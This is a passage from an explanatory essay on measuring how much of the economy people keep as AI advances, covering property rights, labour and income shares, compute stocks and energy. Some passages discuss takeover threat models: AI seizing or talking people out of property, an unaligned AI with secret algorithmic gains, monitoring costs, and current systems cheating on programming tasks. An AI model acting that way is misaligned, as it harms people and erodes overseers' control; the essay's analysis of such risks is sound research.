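|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.05% | 3.07% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% |

Most of the effect comes from whether wealth matters at all rather than how strongly it matters. With competition, households initially save around 80% of everything the economy produces, which Maresca calls extreme. Without competition, they spend more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years because they expect to be rich later.

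Every household in the model has the same wealth and beliefs, so they all save equally and end up with equal shares, having given up consumption for no relative advantage. Maresca compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Real households differ, and he points out that most probably expect life to go on as it is. If only a few people or AI systems saved for the transition, they would gain on everyone else, and a λ above 1 would multiply that gain.

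### Whether property rights would last

All of these calculations assume that owners keep what they own. Critics of Trammell and Patel's essay attacked this assumption more than any step in its economics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, compared relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" in crayon on a card and waving it at the sea. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, said that property had not survived changes of this size in the past. Kulveit described faith in AI shares as a second stage of denial, which people reach once they stop believing that their labour will always be valuable.

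*On Owning Galaxies*, an essay about the idea that shares in AI companies will one day buy moons and galaxies, develops the argument further. Property rights are entries in government databases, and they hold only because someone is willing to enforce them. The Spanish took the Aztecs' gold because they had better weapons. An AI far more powerful than any government would have no more reason to respect a share certificate than the Spanish had to respect the Aztecs' ownership. It might not need to break the law, since it could probably talk people into signing their property away.

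One reply is that AI systems would want property rights out of self-interest. In *The case for AI property rights*, Assadi argues that seizing property is unattractive even when it is easy, because everyone who sees it happen fears being next. Like Salib and Goldstein, he would therefore let AI systems own property. He defended the proposal at length in AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026). Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, which sells training environments to AI developers.

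*On Owning Galaxies* accepts that AI systems might respect one another's property but sees no reason for them to include humans. History supports this view, since governments have often robbed one group while protecting everyone else. Assadi's argument is strongest when nobody can tell who would be robbed next, but it is easy to draw a line between humans and AI systems. That would be harder if the two had lent each other money and owned parts of the same companies. Even if Assadi is right, his proposal protects what people already have, not their share of total wealth. AI systems that earned wages and saved most of them could come to own nearly everything without taking anything from anyone.

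In the comments under *On Owning Galaxies*, the blogger Scott Alexander defended a narrower claim, that money could keep its value after the transition. He agreed that nobody gets anything if AI is misaligned. But companies now train their systems to follow a written specification, which includes obeying the law. If this kept working as the systems became more powerful, he argued, the new economy could grow out of the old one. The people in charge would be rich and have little reason or time to abolish wealth. In Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, he also doubts that AI systems will equalize human wealth out of benevolence, since their makers would first have to tell them to act on their own moral judgment.

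Others objected that current systems cheat on programming tasks, so they have not really absorbed the rules. Alexander answered that he was not calling them fully aligned. He meant that if people survive at all, it may be because this kind of training eventually succeeded. His claim is conditional and includes no estimate of how likely property is to last.

People could also keep their money without having much influence. Alexander pointed to *AI 2027*, a scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues. In one of its endings, owners of AI shares become billionaires and trillionaires, but even the richest rank below the few people who control the AI systems. Distance also makes ownership of a galaxy harder to protect. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) points out that neighbouring galaxies might not learn of a conquest for millions of years, so the threat of later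 punishment would be a weak deterrent.

Market prices cannot fully reflect these dangers. If buyers fear that everything will be seized, all prices fall together and the human share stays the same. If only human property is at risk, a chip still has the same market price whoever owns it. Suppose people hold $99 and an AI holds $1, and there is an even chance that the AI will take everything. The human share of wealth is 99% today, but the expected future share is only 49.5%.

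## The share of work and income that goes to people

Market wealth leaves out people's ability to work, which is what most of them live on. Income reflects that ability because it includes wages. Income also gives an early sign of where wealth is heading, since the income that people and AI systems save becomes wealth.

### Three shares that can move apart

The labour share is the part of national income that pays for human work. The human share of income also includes what people receive as owners, such as rent, interest and profits. The human share of tasks is the fraction of tasks in the economy that people do themselves, whatever the pay.

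Suppose an economy has an income of $100 a year. People do all the work for $60 in wages and receive the other $40 as owners, so the labour share is 60% and the human share of income is 100%. Robots then take over every job, and income rises to $1,000, all of which goes to the robots' owners. If the owners are all people, the human share of income is still 100%, although the labour share and the human share of tasks have both fallen to zero.

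The human share of income can also fall while the labour share stays the same. If AI systems in the original economy come to own most of the capital and collect $30 of the $40 of capital income, people still do all the work and the labour share is still 60%, but the human share of income falls to 70%.

Official statistics have no category for wages paid to AI. A firm's payment for an AI service is revenue for the company that sells it, and much of this may end up as profit. The labour share can therefore fall when AI replaces workers, even if people own all of the AI.

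### Two formulas from 2025

An economist at Newcastle University has proposed formulas that do treat AI systems as earners. Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment*, defines human economic power as the human part of all labour income:

human economic power = human wages ÷ (human wages + AI wages)

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do every task people can. In the model, AI does a fraction *a* of all work and people do the rest. As *a* rises, the human wage rate falls exponentially from 1, following e^(−*ka*), and the AI wage rate rises towards a ceiling *w*, following *w*(1 − e^(−*ka*)). The constant *k* sets how quickly human wages fall as AI does more of the work.

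The result depends heavily on *w*. Suppose *k* is 5 and AI does half the work. If *w* is 1, the same as the original human wage, human economic power is 8%. If *w* is 0.01, it is 90%. Stiefenhofer expects *w* to be close to zero, because AI labour will be very cheap. Human wages are equally low in both cases, but a cheap competitor has a small wage bill, so people appear to keep nearly all their power until the last jobs go. When AI does everything, the formula gives exactly zero. (The paper's own figure for that point is e^(−*k*), which is close to zero only if *k* is large.)

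The formula also ignores property. If we credit the robots in the $1,000 economy with wages, the formula puts human economic power at zero even though people receive all the income.

A second formula, the "power shift" function that Stiefenhofer (2025), in *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI*, introduced two months later, fixes this by counting all income:

power shift = (AI wages + income from AI-owned capital) ÷ total income

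Subtracting the result from 1 gives the human share of income. But the paper's main example cannot produce the shift in power it is meant to illustrate. It uses a Cobb–Douglas production function, in which output is the product of the inputs, each raised to a fixed exponent. Each input then earns a fixed fraction of income. If the exponents are 0.4 for human labour, 0.3 for human capital, 0.2 for AI labour and 0.1 for AI capital, AI receives 30% of income whether there are a thousand AI workers or a billion. The shares change only if the exponents change, and the model includes no mechanism that would change them.

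It is also unclear who receives the AI's income. The formula refers to capital that AI owns, but much of Stiefenhofer's discussion is about a small elite that owns the AI. If that elite collects everything the AI earns, the human share of income is 100%, regardless of the power shift function's value.

### How wages can survive while the labour share vanishes

In *We Won't be Missed*, a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) volume, Restrepo (2025) works out what happens to wages in the long run if AGI arrives. He assumes that every kind of work can be done with some finite amount of computing power, and that the world's computing power grows without limit.

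He divides work into two types. Bottleneck work must expand for the economy to keep growing, and if it doesn't, its price rises without limit. Producing energy and delivering goods are likely examples. Supplementary work, which might include crafts and hospitality, can stay the same size while everything else grows.

Restrepo proves that AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work. If only people did some type of bottleneck work, the amount of that work would stay fixed while the rest of the economy grew, so each extra unit would become increasingly valuable. Eventually it would be worth moving computing power there from other uses. Some supplementary work may stay entirely human, but only because people do it too cheaply for automation to be worthwhile.

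Once AI can do a worker's job, the worker is worth the computing power needed to replace them. Suppose a unit of computing power produces $5 of output, and replacing any one of 100 workers would take 10 units. Each worker then earns $50. If the economy also has 1,000 units of computing power, output is $10,000 and the labour share is 50%. If computing power grows to 99,000 units, output rises to $500,000. Each worker still earns $50, but the labour share falls to 1%.

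In general, if *H* is the computing power needed to replicate all human work and *Q* is the computing power of all machines, the long-run labour share is at most

*H* ÷ (*Q* + *H*)

Restrepo uses estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ calculations per second. For eight billion people, that makes *H* roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁸. An estimate for early 2023 put *Q* at about 10²¹, so machines would need 80,000 to 8 million times as much computing power as they had then to bring the limit on workers' share of income down to half. He cites a long-run estimate of 10⁵⁴ for *Q*, which would leave workers at most about one part in 10²⁶ of income. If AI can do human work with less computing power than a brain uses, *H* is smaller and the labour share falls sooner.

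Restrepo shows that total wages in the model still never fall below their level before AGI. Some of the workers could always set up a zone without AI and produce what they used to. If that would raise total output, a competitive economy would already be doing it, so their work outside the zone must be worth at least as much. The argument weakens if the zone also needs land or energy, because its members would have to compete with the AI economy for those resources. The result also applies only to total wages. If better algorithms suddenly automate the last task that a group of workers can do, their wages drop at once.

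Workers lose the power to disrupt production in every version. In the example with 99,000 units of computing power, output would fall by 1% if all workers went on strike. In an economy without AGI, where the labour share is 60% and output follows a Cobb–Douglas function, output falls by 34% if half the workers stop and to zero if they all do. A labour share of 60% therefore understates how much the economy depends on people today, while a labour share of 1% in Restrepo's economy accurately reflects that dependence.

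Nearly all income goes to whoever owns the computing power. Restrepo suggests paying a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and sharing out the returns. Either policy could keep the human share of income high, but it wouldn't restore the leverage workers had from being able to strike.

### Whether people run out of tasks

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) ask whether there will always be some tasks that only people can do. They divide work into very small tasks and rank them by complexity, which they prefer to measure by how much computing a machine needs for each. In their model, machines can do every task below a complexity threshold that rises over time. The tasks complement one another, so having more of one does little to make up for a shortage of another.

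In the model, people's share of tasks can be very different from their share of income. At the start, they do 39% of tasks but receive 66% of income, because their tasks are the scarce ones.

If human tasks have a maximum complexity, machines eventually reach it. Korinek and Suh simulate this happening after 20 years and after 5 years. In the 20-year scenario, wages rise slightly and then collapse before automation is complete. With the paper's parameter values, wages fall to a little over a third of their starting level. The economy then grows by 18% a year while wages stay flat, so the labour share halves about every four years. In the 5-year scenario, wages collapse after about three years.

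This fall in wages is consistent with Restrepo's result that total wages never fall below their old level, because the two models start from different points. Restrepo's workers start without machines and can always go back to working without them. In Korinek and Suh's model, machines have already raised wages at the start. When labour stops being scarce, workers lose that gain, and their wage falls to exactly what they would have earned without machines.

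If complexity has no maximum, some tasks always remain for people, but that isn't enough to protect their income. Their income also depends on how quickly the remaining tasks disappear compared with how quickly the economy builds up capital. The rates in this table follow from the parameter values in the simulations.

| Remaining human tasks automated each year | Wages in the long run | Labour share in the long run |
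|---|---|---|
| Less than 9% | Grow as fast as output | Settles above zero |
| 9% to 18% | Grow more slowly than output | Falls towards zero |
| More than 18% | Collapse and stay flat | Falls towards zero |

The paper gives a labour share approaching one for the middle row, but this appears to be a slip, since its own growth rates imply that the share approaches zero. When wages grow by 12% a year, for instance, output grows by 18%.

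The human share of tasks falls towards zero in all three rows. In the top row, people do a shrinking fraction of the work but still receive a steady share of income, because what they do is indispensable and becomes more valuable as capital grows. Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, which automates 1% of the remaining tasks each year, is an example. A measure based on tasks would show a near-total loss in that scenario, though the labour share would fall only slightly.

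A wage collapse need not be permanent either. In a fourth scenario, a burst of automation drives wages down, but a long tail of harder tasks remains for people to do. By about the ninth year, the economy has built enough capital to make labour scarce again, and wages recover.

The case for a maximum is that the brain's computing capacity is finite, so the tasks people can do must be too. Korinek and Suh argue that this is consistent with new technology always having created new jobs, because new jobs recombine old tasks. Writing prompts for an AI system, for example, involves deciding what one wants, reading the answer and judging it, all of which people did before. This makes a maximum more plausible, though the essay *Under what conditions do humans lose wage share?* suggests that people might raise it by enhancing their own abilities.

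The essay also reports an objection from Trammell that applies even if there is no maximum. High wages give firms a reason to automate well-paid work. Korinek and Suh treat the pace of automation as given, but if it speeds up whenever human work becomes valuable, an economy may not stay in the top row for long.

Scarce natural resources make the outlook for wages worse. When Korinek and Suh add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals, to their model, labour always eventually stops being scarce, however many tasks remain. In one simulation, where the resource earns 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years. But wages would keep growing if society reserved enough "nostalgic jobs" for people, such as priest and judge, even when machines could do them.

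### How work and spending steer the economy

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the labour share matters for more than income and bargaining power. In their view, economies, cultures and states have served people reasonably well largely because they needed people to run them. As AI takes over that work, the need disappears, and so does much of the pressure to serve people, even if no AI system seizes power or disobeys an order. Losses in one area can also spread to others, for example if companies use their growing wealth to lobby against rules that protect workers.

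People influence the economy as both consumers and workers. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, so firms mostly produce what people want to buy. Workers can also strike or refuse jobs in industries they think are harmful. Most of people's influence, however, comes from ordinary decisions that nobody thinks of as steering the economy. For example, someone can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas all found it worthwhile to help supply it, and the customer can pay mainly because they do useful work themselves.

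If AI replaces human work, people lose their influence over production and, unless they have other income, over demand. Kulveit and colleagues describe two degrees of loss. In relative disempowerment, people stay rich through capital ownership or government payments, but AI systems direct more and more of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to afford necessities because AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials.

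People who own the machines would still have money to spend, so the argument is weaker for demand than for production. But ownership doesn't preserve all of their influence over demand. In Korinek and Suh's model, where people own everything, full automation makes investment so profitable that households go from consuming 78% of output to 44%, and the rest goes into new capital. If AI systems choose those investments, they decide how more than half of output is used, even though the human share of income is still 100%.

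Kulveit and colleagues argue that owners who told their AI systems to invest only in what people want would be at a competitive disadvantage, since firms that insist on close human oversight will be slower than firms that don't. They add that the economy can drift away from what people want even when each AI system does as its owner asks. An AI that manages a pension fund may faithfully seek the highest return, which may come from selling equipment to other firms' AI systems. This is a serious problem for Christiano's rule of counting an aligned AI's resources as human, because every system in the example could be aligned and people could still have little say over what the economy produces. How serious it is depends on how much return owners would give up to keep that say, which nobody knows.

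To detect such a drift, Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP separately from both labour and capital. That share needs a precise definition, because in the $1,000 robot economy it is 100% if it means the value AI produces, but zero if it means the income AI keeps. They also propose tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make and how much money those systems spend without supervision, which comes closer to measuring effective control.

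### What people track now

The labour share has the longest record. Kulveit and colleagues estimate that it has been around 60% of US GDP for over a century. The level depends partly on how statisticians divide a shopkeeper's earnings between wages and profit. A narrower official series, for American businesses outside farming, fell by several percentage points after 2000, long before AI could have replaced many workers. A further fall alone would therefore not show that AI was the cause.

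*Tracking AI Influence* is a public dashboard that collects indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and society, along with news about gradual disempowerment. Its stated concern is that as AI takes over human roles, it will erode the mechanisms that keep societies working for people.

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code merged into the company's software in May 2026, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Google's Sundar Pichai said in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. Both companies sell AI coding tools and measured their own work. The two figures are not directly comparable because their definitions and dates differ, and neither covers decisions about what software to build.

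Anthropic's index of September 2026 comes closer to those decisions. It estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads", a level that Anthropic calls AL4 and that still involves human supervision. The estimate rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings, so an error in how they rate such work would affect the whole index. Even if the 26% is right, people still control that research if the supervisors understand it well enough to redirect it.

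Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026), in *The Agentic Economy*, similarly distinguish using AI from delegating to it. They gather statistics on AI adoption, investment, robots and electricity use, but acknowledge that none of these directly measures how much firms delegate. Measuring delegation would require records of which tasks firms hand to AI and how often people override it, and no such records exist worldwide.

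### When heavy use is not a loss

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that many proposed measures of disempowerment don't separate uses of AI that empower people from uses that disempower them. If every programmer has AI write all their code, the measured human share of the work is zero, yet the programmers may be building things they could never have built before. A commenter compares this to a piano, which lets a composer do far more than they could with their voice alone. The piano makes all the sound, but people generally don't think this reduces the composer's influence.

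The objection is good, and it applies to code shares and Anthropic's index as much as to the human share of tasks. It has less force against the labour share, because a programmer who is happy with an AI assistant may still lose their wages and their power to strike once the assistant can do the work without them.

The essay proposes supplementing adoption figures with other evidence, starting with interviews. People can describe things that statistics don't cover, such as whether they feel able to reject an AI's suggestion. But they may feel in control when they aren't, especially if the AI has influenced what they want.

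Another proposal is to test whether people can predict important features of what a system will do. An artist who can realise a particular vision has more control than one who generates a hundred images and picks the best, because the second artist doesn't know what will come out. A prediction test also helps where formal measures of power can go wrong. They can assign enormous power to someone who has a remote control for the universe but no idea what the buttons do, though that person has very little power in practice. But good predictions alone don't show control, since a prisoner may predict the guards' routine perfectly without being able to change it.

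The third proposal is to test whether people really review the AI decisions they approve, by sending them examples they ought to flag. Suppose two teams each have AI write 80% of their code, and an auditor slips 50 serious flaws into the code that each team reviews. One team catches 45 and the other catches 5. Their adoption figures are identical, but only the first team exercises much control. The auditor would also need to know how many flaws the teams caught when people wrote the code, since reviewers missed flaws before AI too.

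Of the three, this check gives the most direct evidence about effective control, and a company could start using it now. Another commenter on the essay warns that it would mostly find failures that auditors expect and can easily stage. It could also miss failures caused by the organisation rather than the reviewer. Someone who spots a real flaw may keep quiet for fear of liability, or report it to a company that takes months to respond.

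## Computing power as the measure

Restrepo's limit on the labour share is based on a comparison between the computing power of machines and the amount needed to replicate all human work. Computing power, or compute, can also be used by itself as a measure of influence. If machines come to do most of the world's thinking, whoever directs them will direct most of that thinking, including decisions about what to build, whom to lend to and how to win an election.

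### What to count

A chip's speed is the number of operations, such as multiplications, that it performs each second. The installed stock is the combined speed of all the chips in service. The amount of computing done over a period also depends on how long the chips run. A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations per second completes about 3 × 10²² operations in a year if it never stops, and half as many if it is idle half the time. Most public estimates cover the installed stock rather than the computing done.

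Adding up different chips requires a common unit. *AI Chip Sales*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, converts them all into equivalents of the Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip in 2023 and 2024. The conversion compares the chips' peak speeds at arithmetic with 8-bit numbers. Google's TPUv7 does this arithmetic about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

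Peak speed can be a poor guide to usefulness. Nvidia designed the H20 for the Chinese market under US export controls, and Epoch AI counts it as only 0.15 of an H100. But the H20's memory is slightly faster than the H100's, and memory often limits an AI system when it is answering users.

### The stock and its owners

By the end of 2025, chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Installation takes time, so probably only 12 to 16 million of these were running. The stock tripled during 2025. Epoch AI later found that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. These are estimates, because chip companies do not consistently disclose their sales, and a typical figure's uncertainty range spans a factor of about two.

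Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute, more than anyone else, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, also according to Epoch AI. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computing power they rent abroad. A company's nationality doesn't show where its chips are. American companies often build data centres in other countries, whose governments could shut them down.

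None of this concentration lowers the human share by legal title, since people own all of these companies.

### Owning, renting and aiming

OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in a count of owners because they rent nearly all their computing power. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company that provides them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) instead counts chips by who uses them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1.0 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1.0 to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products. Together, the five labs probably used less than half of the chips then running.

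The use of computing power can shift from one company to another without a change in ownership. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre with about 300,000 H100-equivalents that belongs to its rival xAI (now SpaceXAI). Use may also become more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the total, they will have about 80% within five years.

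Neither count shows who sets the goals of the models running on the chips. When a customer uses an OpenAI model on Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI has trained the model and shares the revenue, Microsoft runs the chips, and the customer sets the task. Epoch AI considers it debatable whether this is OpenAI's compute, since OpenAI has no operational control over it. The human share is the same whichever of the three is in charge, as long as at least one of them can redirect the model. If none of them can, people have lost effective control of the chips, whoever owns or rents them.

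### Comparing brains with chips

People still do most of their thinking with their brains, so a count of the world's thinking should include brains as well as chips. Let *B* be the computing power of all human brains, *C* the computing power of all AI chips, and *p* the fraction of *C* that people direct. Then

human share of thinking = (*B* + *p* × *C*) ÷ (*B* + *C*)

*B* is the hardest of these to estimate. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith suggested that about 10¹⁵ operations per second might be enough to match a brain. That estimate is old, and it is very uncertain, partly because nobody knows how much of the brain's activity a computer would have to imitate. Restrepo's main range, 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, lies entirely above Carlsmith's estimate.

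An H100 also performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, according to the online reference page *Compute & Hardware*, so one H100 counts as roughly one brain. (It is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, but a factor of two hardly matters here.) The researcher Carl Shulman makes the same comparison in the podcast episode *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*.

Eight billion brains would then perform 8 × 10²⁴ operations per second. If 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, they could perform 1.6 × 10²² operations per second, so brains would have had 500 times as much computing power as AI chips. Even if people had directed none of the chips, their share of thinking would have been 99.8%.

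The table shows how this changes if the brain estimate is 100 times too high or too low. The last two columns give the year in which chips would match brains if the stock grew 2.5-fold or 1.5-fold a year from the end of 2025.

| Operations per second in one brain | Human share at the end of 2025, if people directed no chips | Chips match brains, at 2.5-fold growth | Chips match brains, at 1.5-fold growth |
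|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 83% | 2027 | 2029 |
| 10¹⁵ | 99.8% | 2032 | 2041 |
| 10¹⁷ | 99.998% | 2037 | 2052 |

At the faster rate, a brain estimate 100 times larger delays the crossing by only about five years. If people directed no chips, their share would fall abruptly, from 86% two years before the crossing to 14% two years after it.

The faster rate may not last. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI argues that the leading labs can keep quadrupling their computing power every year only if AI begins to speed up economic growth dramatically.

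Long after chips overtake brains in total computing power, the human share would depend almost entirely on *p*, the fraction of chips that people direct, because brains would make up so little of the total. If chips had 99 times as much computing power as brains and people directed 60% of the chips, the human share would be 60.4%.

### Why a brain's worth of chips is not a person

A chip that matches a brain's speed doesn't necessarily have a brain's abilities because, as Shulman points out, what computing power can do depends on the best software available. With poor software, 16 million H100s are much less useful than 16 million people. They would be much more useful if the software were as good as the best human experts, because every chip could run a copy of the best expert and work 8,760 hours a year, compared with about 2,000 for a full-time employee.

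A count of AI workers still depends on software, as a count of operations does. In a report listed in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, Jason Li estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million of the most advanced AI agents at once, or billions of agents based on efficient open models. The same hardware could therefore amount to a workforce smaller than Germany's or larger than China's.

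Better software also brings forward the date when chips match human brains in total computing power. Suppose each brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and the stock of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, but better algorithms also every year double what each chip can do. The useful computing power of chips then grows fivefold a year and matches that of brains in 2029 instead of 2032.

### Chips do not store influence for long

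AI chips generally last several years, though Epoch AI notes that the exact lifetime is controversial. Epoch AI does not subtract retired chips from its totals, because old chips are so few compared with new ones. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, chips more than two years old make up at most 16% of it.

A fixed stock of chips would quickly lose its share of the world's computing power even if the chips never wore out. Suppose a company owns half of the world's compute and then stops buying. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, the company will have about 3% of it after three years, with every chip still working. Someone who wants influence in 2050 therefore cannot get it by storing chips today. They would have to rent the chips out or use them to earn money, and buy new ones with the income.

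A holder's share of compute therefore mostly reflects what they bought in the past two years. It can give an early warning of a change in who is investing, but it is a poor predictor of what anyone will hold ten years later. Wear would matter more if growth stopped. If the total stock stayed constant and chips lasted five years, owners would have to replace a fifth of their chips every year to keep their share.

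### Compute needs other things to be useful

Compute has so far been a poor substitute for people because computers could do only a few kinds of work. People can do every kind, so when a country's population doubles, Shulman says, its output eventually doubles or more. The world now does billions of times as much arithmetic as it did when people performed calculations for a living, but the extra arithmetic was worth less and less because other inputs did not keep up. Doubling the world's compute has raised the computer industry's revenue by roughly 15%.

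Computing power can't affect much without electricity, data and usually somebody's permission. If an AI system designs a new drug in an afternoon, researchers still have to test the design in a laboratory, and a regulator has to approve the drug before anyone can sell it. People control most of these things today, so an AI system that took over 1% of the world's chips would probably have much less than 1% of the world's influence, at least if people noticed and could cut off the power.

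### How long equal compute could mean equal influence

The symmetry condition requires that equal holdings give equal prospects, and compute has one advantage over money in meeting it. A count of dollars ignores differences in how well their holders plan, but if machines plan using computing power, a count of compute includes part of those differences.

Measuring computing power leaves out differences in algorithms, which can be very large. A report by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, listed by Epoch AI, finds that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. Better hardware explains only a little of this, since AI chips have historically become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Much of the rest probably comes from better algorithms and smaller models, though price cuts may have contributed.

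The improvements don't change how influence is divided between holders of chips if everyone adopts them, but they do if one side keeps them secret. An unaligned AI with 1% of all chips would have 12% of the world's useful computing power if it got 13 times as much out of each chip as people do. People may face a further disadvantage if they use some of their chips to monitor their own AI systems. If each side had half of all chips and people used a quarter of theirs for monitoring, people would have only 43% of the compute available for everything else.

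The total amount of compute in an economy, *Q*, could matter too. In an extension of his model, Restrepo lets AI do scientific research. Technology then improves in proportion to *Q*^(1/β), where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. If we ignore the small contribution of human workers, output is proportional to *Q*^(1 + 1/β). If β is 1, an economy with twice as much compute eventually produces four times as much.

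Restrepo describes a single economy, but the formula suggests what might happen if rivals kept their discoveries from each other. With β at 1, a side with 60% of the compute would produce 69% of the output. This would help people as long as they held most of the chips and shared what they learned. If 99 companies each held 1% of the chips and kept secrets from one another, none would have an advantage over an AI with the remaining 1%.

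Compute may therefore work best as a unit for a limited time. At present, it does too little without human help for equal amounts to mean equal influence. Shulman expects this to change as AI becomes able to do more kinds of work, and expects the gain from doubling compute to rise from a fifth of a doubling to a full doubling or more. Holders with equally good algorithms and equal access to electricity, data and markets might then have nearly equal prospects per chip.

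But once machines can build chips and power plants by themselves, a holder's current stock of chips may matter less than the energy and raw materials available to make and run more. Restrepo's model partly accounts for this, since *Q* stands for a bundle of computing power and energy when the model covers physical work.

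## Energy and matter as the measure

Every person and machine is made of matter and needs energy to function. An AI system that built its own chips and power plants might manage without money, but it would still need electricity and silicon. Physical units also keep their meaning over time. Boiling a kettle takes the same number of joules whether electricity costs 10 or 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a share counted in joules does not jump when prices change.

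### Energy, power and free energy

Energy is the capacity to do work, such as lifting a weight or driving a current. Its unit is the joule, which is about enough to lift an apple one metre. Power is energy per second, and one watt is one joule per second.

A holder can have a large share of stored energy and a small share of power (energy supplied per unit of time), or the reverse. Suppose people own a coal seam that contains 100 units of energy and burn one unit a year, while an AI system owns solar panels that deliver one unit a year. People have all the stored energy but only half the power, and their coal, unlike the sunlight, will run out in a century.

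Some energy cannot do any work. The sea contains a lot of heat, but a ship can't run on it, because heat drives an engine only by flowing to something colder. Free energy is the part of a store of energy that can be turned into work. In surroundings at temperature *T*₀, at most a fraction 1 − *T*₀/*T* of the heat at temperature *T* can be turned into work, with both temperatures in kelvins. If the surroundings are at 300 K (27°C), a million joules of heat at 600 K include 500,000 joules of free energy, while a million joules at 310 K include only about 32,000. Two holders with these stores would have equal energy, but one could do more than 15 times as much work as the other.

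Free energy is therefore the better measure, but official statistics do not use it. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026), the world's total energy supply passed 600 exajoules (1 exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules) in 2025, and 86% of it came from fossil fuels. This total includes all the energy in the fuel, although combustion wastes roughly two thirds of that energy, as Carbon Brief's *Six charts show how clean power was world's largest source* points out. For solar and wind power, the total includes only the electricity they generate.

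Suppose people burn 100 units of coal to generate 38 units of electricity, and AI systems get 38 units from solar panels. By the official method, people have 72% of the energy, even though both sides can run the same number of machines. Counting free energy where each side uses it, in this case as electricity, would help. The count would then depend on how good each side's equipment is, as well as on what it owns. Counting the free energy in the coal would not help, because nearly all the energy in coal is free energy and the power plant wastes most of it.

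### The Kardashev scale

In 1964 the astronomer Nikolai Kardashev proposed ranking civilisations by their power. Type I had roughly the power humanity had at the time, Type II the power of a star, and Type III the power of a galaxy. Carl Sagan later suggested a continuous version, usually written as

*K* = (log₁₀ *P* − 6) ÷ 10

where *P* is the civilisation's power in watts. Type I is now 10¹⁶ watts, and each further type requires ten billion times as much. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, converts the world's 600.3 exajoules in 2025 to an average of 1.9 × 10¹³ watts. The logarithm of that is 13.28, so *K* is 0.73. Humanity would need about 500 times as much power to reach Type I.

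*The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) gives humanity a *K* of anywhere from 0.55 to 0.76, depending on the exact definition, so the second decimal place means little.

The scale was designed to compare civilisations that might differ in energy use by a factor of billions, so it is a poor way to track a share. If AI systems took half of the world's energy, humanity's *K* would fall only from 0.73 to 0.70. If they took 90%, it would fall to 0.63. Comparing watts directly would show such a loss more clearly.

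### How the total decides the share

People control close to 100% of the energy that is bought and sold. But this commercial supply is only about one part in 10,000 of the sunlight reaching Earth, which is about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts. Most of the supply comes from fossil fuels, so this ratio is not the fraction of current sunlight that people capture. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014) put the output of solar panels at about one part in ten million of the sunlight reaching Earth. In 2025, solar power supplied 8.7% of the world's electricity, or one or two parts in a million of that sunlight.

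Suppose AI systems build enough solar panels to turn 1% of Earth's sunlight into electricity, while people keep the energy supply they have now. The AI systems then have about 90 times as much energy as people. The human share of energy in use falls from nearly 100% to about 1%, but the human supply remains equal to about 0.01% of all the sunlight that reaches Earth. The second measure doesn't show the change because the sunlight that AI systems gained had belonged to nobody.

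Plants also capture sunlight, and people take a good part of what they capture. Ecologists call this the human appropriation of net primary production. Net primary production is the carbon plants take in over a year, minus what they use to stay alive. People appropriate it by harvesting plants and changing land so that less grows there.

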